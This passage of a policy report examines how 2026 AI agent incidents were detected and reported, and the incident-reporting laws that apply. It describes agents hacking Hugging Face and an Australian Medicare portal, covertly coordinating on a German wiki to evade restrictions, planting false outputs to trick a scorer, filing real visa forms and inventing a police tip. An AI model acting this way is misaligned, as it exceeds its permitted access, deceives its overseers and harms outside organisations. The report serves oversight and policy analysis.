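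According to Wijk and colleagues, the transcripts show that the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in late July that the models might not have considered their work to be cheating. Hugging Face could not have settled the question from its own logs, which recorded the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

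### OpenAI's openness and its control of the scope

OpenAI can fairly claim to have behaved better than many operators in earlier cases. It told Hugging Face about its probable role on the day it found the connection, and told the public a day later. By contrast, Cruise left the most damaging fact out of its first written reports. OpenAI's technical report also describes the decision of 27 June to let the test continue, which outsiders probably would not have discovered. When the reviewers found their data too narrow, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data.

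On the forum LessWrong, where a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* was posted, one reader complained that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the review independent, because OpenAI could redact it and the reviewers needed OpenAI's goodwill to get access to future incidents. The reviewers confirmed that OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and that it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They said that concern about discouraging companies from inviting reviewers in future had influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. They also said that, except where their report notes it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to those conclusions.

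The choice of questions seems a more serious problem than the redactions. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, on topics such as which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. The reviewers did not assess the extent of the damage or OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published.

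The terms therefore excluded the question of why OpenAI had not noticed sooner. The NTSB would have made that question central, as it did with Enbridge and the FAA. A private team with six days and no legal powers could hardly have done the same, but it could have interviewed the responders from 27 June if OpenAI had agreed.

OpenAI's account of the break-in is easier to trust than its account of what its staff knew in May and June, because only the break-in has a second record. Hugging Face kept its own logs, and the two companies' dates agree, although they also exchanged information during the investigation. The technical report does not identify the team that first saw agents using the internet, or the people that team told.

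## Other AI incidents of 2026 and who noticed them

Hugging Face noticed the July break-in a week before OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible. In most other AI incidents that came to light in 2026, the organisation running the agents was apparently first to recognise the failure, usually while searching old records. Some of the people affected had seen something odd and taken it for spam, and others seem to have noticed nothing.

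Three of the incidents below involve agents from OpenAI, and three involve agents from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The last occurred in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models.

| Incident | Start | Who noticed first | Detection lag | Those affected told | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (OpenAI) | 24 May 2026 | A wiki moderator, by 2 June, apparently as spam | Unknown; 28 days if the researchers' inference is right | Unknown; the wiki's host had heard nothing by 9 September | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September |
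| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI, by 12 August | At most 54 days | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, late September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July 2026 (first data taken) | Hugging Face, by 13 July | About 9 days | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Intrusions at three organisations (Anthropic) | April 2026 or later | Apparently Anthropic | Unknown; at most about 4 months | Unknown | Anthropic, 30 July |
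| Visa forms (Anthropic) | August 2025 | Apparently Anthropic | Unknown; at most about 14 months | 8 October 2026 | Anthropic and the State Department, October |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, 28 September (a spam filter had blocked it) | 72 days | 7 October | Anthropic, October |
| Test runs (UK institute) | July 2026 | Unknown | At most 5 weeks | Unknown | The institute, 4 August |

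### A German wiki as a message board

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, had received only about 20 edits in ten years when AI agents started posting there on 24 May 2026. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the report that made the activity public, concludes that the agents were working on a timed task that involved looking up facts online. They were supposed only to read web pages, but they found a way to post and used the wiki to share answers and advice on getting around their restrictions. The report counts about 18,000 posts, most of them on DseWiki.

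*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that a moderator noticed the new pages on 2 June and cleaned them up. The site had about two edits a year, so a burst of new pages was easy to spot, but it was harder to recognise as a company's AI agents breaking their restrictions. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, but anybody can choose such a name. The moderator was the first outsider known to have seen a sign of the failure, but apparently did not know what it was. Deleting pages did not stop the agents, which made about 13,000 more edits in the week from 16 June.

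The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a final batch on 1 and 2 July. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. The Hugging Face attack had prompted their search. They and two colleagues published the report on 4 September.

### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

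The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records, so they used visits to the wiki to infer when the company had found out. Visits from internet addresses that they link to OpenAI began on 21 June, a day before the agents stopped, and came from 33 such addresses on 26 June. The researchers believe OpenAI had discovered the message board and probably intervened.

If they attributed the addresses correctly, the visits are good evidence that someone at OpenAI had seen the pages by late June. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI stopped the agents because of the wiki, since the task may have been due to end anyway. The visits also overlapped with the events before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, the day after the largest group of visits, OpenAI's responders let a hacking test continue although they had found its agents using an internal message board. There is no public evidence that those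 responders knew about the wiki. If they had known, they might have been more concerned about a second message board.

Reuters relied on people inside or close to OpenAI. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four unnamed people said that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity but met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers. "Weeks" before 4 September suggests August or late July, which is later than the researchers' date. Both accounts could be right if the staff running the task saw the wiki in June and senior officials heard about it later.

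OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own. In its statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces, the company said it had considered the wiki incident a case of *misalignment*, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions, and similar to cases it had already published. This implies that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the researchers' report, but the company did not say when it found out.

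| Claim | Basis | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|
| The agents were OpenAI's | Account names, server addresses | Confirmed |
| OpenAI found the message board around 21 June | Visits to the wiki, then a sudden stop | Gave no date |
| Officials knew weeks before publication and kept quiet | Two unnamed people | Implied earlier knowledge; gave a reason for not publishing |
| Legal advisers and others resisted a wider investigation | Four unnamed people | Denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident |
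| Agents tried to hack the wiki itself | Researchers' evidence and an outside academic's opinion | Disputed that this was hacking |

Some later articles blurred these distinctions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, wrote in Fortune that unnamed employees had told Reuters of pressure from executives to keep quiet, which goes further than what Seetharaman and Satter reported. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, wrote that nobody noticed the activity until late August, but also described moderators deleting the agents' pages in June. The researchers found the edits in late August, which is little evidence of when OpenAI found them.

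The report was published 103 days after the first post on DseWiki. If OpenAI recognised the failure on 21 June, detection took 28 days and disclosure another 75. In that case, its staff noticed fairly quickly, and the larger problem was that the company told nobody outside, or at least not the public. If nobody there recognised it until 14 August, for example, detection took 82 days and disclosure another 21, and OpenAI mainly needed better monitoring. The European Commission has confirmed that it received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but, as Nolan reports, would not say when.

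OpenAI's defence is that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment, which developers have traditionally treated as a research topic and described in general terms. The defence has some merit, because the agents did far less damage to the wiki than to Hugging Face. But a site's owner cannot learn from a general description of how agents misbehave that the site has a problem. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said that DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. He told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, 9 September).

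### The Australian Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in the early hours of 19 June (18 June in the United States). The agent was researching medical spending, as instructed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from the portal, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

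Services Australia did not notice the Medicare breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a search through billions of past training and evaluation runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the company discovered the breach during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might not have searched its records when it did if Hugging Face had not noticed that attack.

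OpenAI waited another 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed a Services Australia address for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of it nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public in late September.

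Up to 54 of the 83 days between the break-in and the email passed before the break-in was detected. The 29 days that followed are harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That is a sensible reason to delay a detailed account, but Services Australia could have started looking for the weakness without one. In the meantime, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete.

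A notice also has to reach someone who will act on it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's explanation that staff treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Services Australia's cybersecurity team was a reasonable technical contact, but a public inbox was a slow way to reach it. There was then a further delay within the government before the news reached the prime minister's office. At Marshall, too, residents' warnings reached an organisation that did not pass them to the pipeline's operator.

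At the hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The suggestion helps OpenAI present itself as having come forward voluntarily, but it is plausible because Services Australia had not detected the break-in in almost twelve weeks. The agency also has less information than OpenAI, which can read what its agent tried to do and in what order.

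OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Kwon said this had let the company alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. KBC's account does not make clear whether the 48 hours began with the break-in or with OpenAI's alarm. If they began with the break-in, this is a large improvement on 83 days. One case is not enough to tell how many others the alarm misses.

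Searching older records is expensive. OpenAI is reviewing tests back to November 2025, and in the week before the hearing it said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to examine about 50 petabytes of data. By the time of the hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

### Anthropic's search through its own tests

Anthropic provides the clearest cases of a developer finding failures that outsiders had not reported. After the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed its past cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models should have had no internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that the review found three cases in which misconfigured test environments had let models reach the internet and gain unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic announced them on 30 July.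 The Anadolu news agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the cases involved three organisations and dated back to April.

Anthropic then extended its search to tests in which models were supposed to use the internet. According to the company's October announcement, quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), reviewers first looked for incidents as severe as the three intrusions and found no more. They then searched for less serious cases in which a model had affected real websites in ways Anthropic had not intended.

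In one case, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the practice copy did not work, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The department counted 20 such applications and processed none. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes them as incomplete and says models filed them "across May and August". PJ Media, an opinion outlet, reports that models filed 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026, and attributes the dates to a State Department official.

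The detection lag depends heavily on the year of the August forms. Anthropic told the government on 8 October 2026. If the forms dated from August 2026, the company would have found them within about ten weeks. By the official's dates, at least 13 months passed before the government heard about the first 19. Anthropic identified most of the October cases in a review it began in July 2026. If the visa forms were among them, their records had been available for at least ten months before anyone looked for this kind of failure.

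In another test, on 18 July 2026, a Claude model came across a website asking for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model invented a sighting near the crime scene and submitted it. A spam filter stopped the message before homicide detectives saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic said the model had apparently been producing example content for its task and had not been trying to mislead anyone.

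The police criticised the delay, nearly nine-tenths of which was detection lag. Anthropic took nine days to notify the police after finding the tip, compared with OpenAI's 29 days in the Medicare case. The model submitted the tip two days after Hugging Face announced its break-in, and Anthropic began its review in the same month. But the reviewers started with hacking tests and serious intrusions, so they were late to reach a tip submitted through an ordinary web form. Starting with the most dangerous cases is sensible, even though it lengthens the detection lag for the rest.

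A confidential hotline would not have revealed the false tip sooner, because nobody outside Anthropic knew that an AI model had sent it. The spam filter protected the detectives, but spam filters don't trace senders. At DseWiki, the moderator's deletions likewise removed some of the nuisance without identifying its source. Only the developer can easily connect a test transcript with a strange message on someone else's website.

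Outside discovery still played an indirect role in these cases, because one company's security monitoring led two AI developers to look for other failures in their own records. Anthropic already had the transcripts, just as the FAA had years of radar data on helicopters near Washington, but began searching them only after the attack on Hugging Face.

It is also hard for outsiders to judge how complete such a search is. KBC reports that Anthropic told the Australian inquiry it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and had found none. The search's sensitivity matters more than the number of transcripts. If it detects half of all breaches and there were two, it would miss both a quarter of the time. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports for Axios that Anthropic has commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour.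 If that organisation searches the transcripts itself, it could help measure what Anthropic's search misses.

### British test runs and "tens of thousands" of episodes

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of the 122 runs. One agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly developed software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute reported the episode on 4 August and found no resulting harm.

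The institute is independent of the companies whose models it tests, but in this case it ran the agents itself. It had allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to see what the agents could do. The result, 8% of runs, therefore does not show how often ordinary AI products misbehave. Unlike in most of the other cases, however, the number of runs is known. By October the institute had described further isolation of its tests and real-time monitoring.

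The largest reported figure comes from Mills, who wrote on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her unnamed sources counted both failed and successful attempts to get past safeguards, in testing and in the real world. Some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

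A total of that size is less surprising given how many tests the companies run. Anthropic's published assessment of Opus 5.5 reports that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of one experiment, in which it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts, perhaps none of which would affect an outside system. Such attempts can still reveal a dangerous tendency, but they are a different kind of event from the Medicare breach.

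Developers have published details of only a few of these episodes. Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026) describes six that OpenAI disclosed by 16 September, in which models covered up mistakes, invented data or moved files onto the open internet. OpenAI later said that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with US government websites, including two Securities and Exchange Commission sites, but did not consider any of these actions breaches. Mills lists attempts to hack US government sites among the episodes, citing the company, other press reports and her sources. A count of serious incidents would therefore depend on who classified them.

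### Why these cases cannot give a capture rate

Dividing the seven incidents in the table by the tens of thousands under investigation gives less than one in a thousand, but this is not the share of serious failures that the public hears about. The larger figure mixes failed attempts in artificial tests with real intrusions, and the table contains only incidents that somebody chose to publish or that outsiders happened to find. A capture rate requires the total number of serious failures, which neither figure measures.

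The share that outsiders noticed first is just as unstable, because it depends on what counts as one incident. In the table, outsiders were the first to notice two of OpenAI's three incidents, if the moderator's discovery of apparent spam counts. If each affected organisation or website is instead a separate incident, OpenAI might get credit for 100 discoveries, assuming it found all the cases about which it notified organisations by itself. Outsiders might get credit for 25: Hugging Face, DseWiki and 23 further sites where investigators found traces of the same agents. Counting this way would lower the outsiders' share from two-thirds to one-fifth. Some of these cases may overlap, which would also change the share.

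Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding new sites after the wiki story appeared. Satter and Seetharaman describe six sets of investigators whose counts differed but all exceeded ten. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. These two counts might seem suitable for a two-list estimate of the total, which depends on how many sites were on both lists. If 15 were on both, the estimate would be 18 × 23 / 15, or about 28. If only 10 were, it would be about 41.

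Reuters does not give the overlap, and the lists are not independent. Many investigators searched for text or usernames that the agents had also left on DseWiki, so they would tend to find the same sites and miss those where agents had written something different. This would make the estimate too low. Von Arx's count may also include sites that others had found first. She told Reuters that nobody knew how much more there was.

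OpenAI could measure its own capture rate for this kind of failure by checking how many of the sites on the researchers' lists its staff had recorded before 4 September, when the first report appeared. If they had recorded 12 of the 23, the rate would be about 52%. But the result would apply only to messages on public websites, where outsiders can look for them, and not to break-ins like the one at Medicare, which left no public trace for volunteers to find.

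## What AI developers must report, and to whom

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves when to tell the Australian government and the Philadelphia police what their agents had done. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report some incidents to a government body, but the state laws mostly cover incidents involving death, injury or enormous damage. California officials concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU about the break-in, though lawyers disagree on whether it had to.

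### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits of leading AI companies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended protecting whistleblowers and creating a system for reporting harm from AI models already in use. Legislators also removed an independent audit requirement from SB 53 to address objections to the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

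The law applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or removes a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
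2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

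New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). An earlier version of the New York law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Both laws take effect at the start of 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report, compared with California's 15 days (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

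### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report such incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines. OpenAI has signed it in full, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

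| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Beginning of 2027 | Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |
| Reportable incident | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as California | Serious incident |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
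| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | State authorities | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
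| Can outsiders report? | Yes | – | Yes, suspected violations of the Act |
| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Same as California | No |
| Internal testing | Yes, except deception that a test was designed to elicit | Same as California | Disputed |
| Must anyone investigate? | No, but the office must review developers' reports | No independent investigation required | No, but the AI Office may demand information and evaluate models |

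Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes the European Commission's draft guidance on it. Reports about general-purpose models instead go to the AI Office under Article 55, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains. The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

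### When the deadline starts

California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. If the Medicare break-in had been reportable under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the law would not have helped OpenAI find the break-in sooner. It also requires a report to the state, not to the organisation whose systems the agent entered.

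A developer that searches its records less often will find fewer incidents to report. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but the company chooses the method.

The developer has to report incidents involving its models even if someone else was running them, as in outside testing. Fischer and Presta describe a test by an outside laboratory in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies. Google told the public almost two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. If an incident like this were reportable under SB 53, Google would have to report it, but the 15 days would begin only when Google discovered it. The law does not require the laboratory to report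 unless it is also a frontier developer.

### Hugging Face and the California threshold

The Hugging Face break-in clearly does not fit three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI did lose control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the loss-of-control category also requires death or bodily injury.

The fourth category is harder to rule out. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents might have used deception against OpenAI, but that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Stronger evidence appeared in August, when the outside reviewers reported that agents had inserted false outputs into some transcripts and hoped to trick the test's scorer. But the false outputs the reviewers examined were minor, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer is neither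 a control nor a form of monitoring.

SB 53's exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. It covers only the fourth category, and only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not whether agents would deceive the company. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes SB 53 as covering incidents outside an evaluation, but the statute's exception is narrower than that.

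The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to meet, because the break-in caused limited financial harm and fell far short of the scale of disaster the law describes. But the statute requires evidence of increased risk, not a disaster. Its definition of catastrophic risk also expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and the agents had carried one out. The law doesn't specify how large an increase must be to count as material, or what to compare it with.

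At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In Mission Local's account, neither Snow nor the office specified which part of the fourth category was missing. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside reviewers published their reports, so he may not have known about the false outputs. His conclusion is defensible, mainly because of the catastrophic-risk requirement, but the evidence in those reports makes it less certain.

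The timing also illustrates Arnold and Llerena's objection that a developer has to know whether its model was deceptive, and what this implies about catastrophic risk, before it can tell whether it must report. Governments collect reports partly to find such things out. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it matched its agents to the attack, the 15-day deadline fell on 4 August, before the reviewers had finished their work. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July.

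State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. According to Mission Local's account, she did not present evidence of a violation. A narrow definition of a reportable incident would also explain an absence of reports.

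There is a practical case for some threshold. If developers had to report 20,000 escape attempts a year, the emergency office would receive about 55 a day, many from artificial tests that affected nobody outside. But real break-ins at other companies are much rarer than failed attempts in tests, and the office could probably review every one. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

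Even a mandatory report might have contained very little. SB 53 requires a report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. OpenAI could have met these requirements without mentioning the warning signs of 27 June, which it disclosed voluntarily.

### OpenAI's notices to the European Union

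OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. After OpenAI also reported the German wiki incident, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the AI Act required such reports to be accurate about a company's proposed measures, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

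LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare break-in. The article suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason.

Lawyers disagree about two parts of that duty. The first is whether the harm at Hugging Face was serious enough. Fischer and Presta write that the Act's definition arguably does not cover the break-in, because it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but are not binding. Fischer and Presta link to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), which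 concludes instead that this incident was reportable and that future ones may not be.

The other dispute is whether the duty covers a model the company is still testing. TNW reports that the obligations in Article 55 begin when a developer places a model on the market. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part, and OpenAI might have had a duty to report that part if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market.

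A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a broader interpretation. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This interpretation would cover the cases in which outsiders most need protection. However, a company's duties could then depend on what an agent did after escaping, which may be hard to establish within five days.

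The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August, about three weeks after the break-in ended. It issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the security and outside evaluation of advanced models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that in October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their incidents, having found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

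A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had earlier called this an investigation. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to begin in December or January. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's annual sales.

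The AI Office can therefore require documents that the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack could only request. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model. But GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation after an incident, or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

### Reports from the public and employees

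Members of the public can confidentially report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a portal linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. It also asks people to explain why the incident qualifies, which outsiders will often be unable to do. For example, the moderator who deleted the agents' pages from DseWiki apparently thought they were spam.

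Employees are more likely to know what happened. SB 53 protects those whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). They may tell their employer or a regulator about violations of the law or about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal costs (Latham & Watkins, *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*).

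The narrow definition of an incident also limits this protection. If the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable, keeping it from the state would not have violated the reporting duty, and an employee who disclosed it would have needed another ground for protection. One possible ground is the law's requirement that a large developer follow its published safety framework. An employee could report that managers had ignored the framework, even if the resulting incident fell below the reporting threshold.

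The European Commission opened an online whistleblower tool for the AI Act in November 2025. People who work with a developer can use it to report suspected violations to the AI Office, anonymously if they wish, and since August 2026 EU whistleblower law has protected those who report violations of the Act. Staff can therefore bypass their employer, but the tool is intended for violations of the Act, so its coverage is least certain for incidents during testing, where the Act's scope is disputed.

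Nobody is publicly known to have used any of these routes in connection with the 2026 incidents. That is weak evidence that nobody has, since California exempts the reports from its public records law and the European tool is confidential. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must publish yearly anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. The people who described resistance inside OpenAI to a wider investigation spoke anonymously to Reuters. SB 53 protects disclosures to employers and regulators, but may not cover disclosures to the press.

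Reports from people can matter even where automated monitoring is extensive. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some of those people may have worked for the operators, so the figure does not measure third-party discovery.

### Voluntary federal measures

Federal agencies have adopted a much broader definition, but companies do not have to use it. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. According to Hoefer, their central term is a "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take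 and compromises the measures its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's instructions are the primary cause.

The Hugging Face break-in easily fits this definition. The forbidden internet access that an internal team at OpenAI noticed in late May probably does too. A report then would have given the agencies more than six weeks' warning before the break-in, although they could not have forced OpenAI to stop the tests.

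The practices also cover near misses, defined as events that create a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and provide channels for sharing both with the three agencies. They recommend that developers keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what agents did, analyse the causes and strengthen controls before resuming operation. This would produce far more information than SB 53's short form. But Hoefer notes that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies that volunteer such accounts therefore take a legal risk that less open competitors avoid.

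After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force created in October, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. On 3 November, Hoefer described the process as still to be designed. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report such breakouts and that American reporting requirements still rested largely on the states. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would override the incident-reporting rules in all three state laws, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong.

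## Proposals for outside reporting, investigation and monitoring of AI developers

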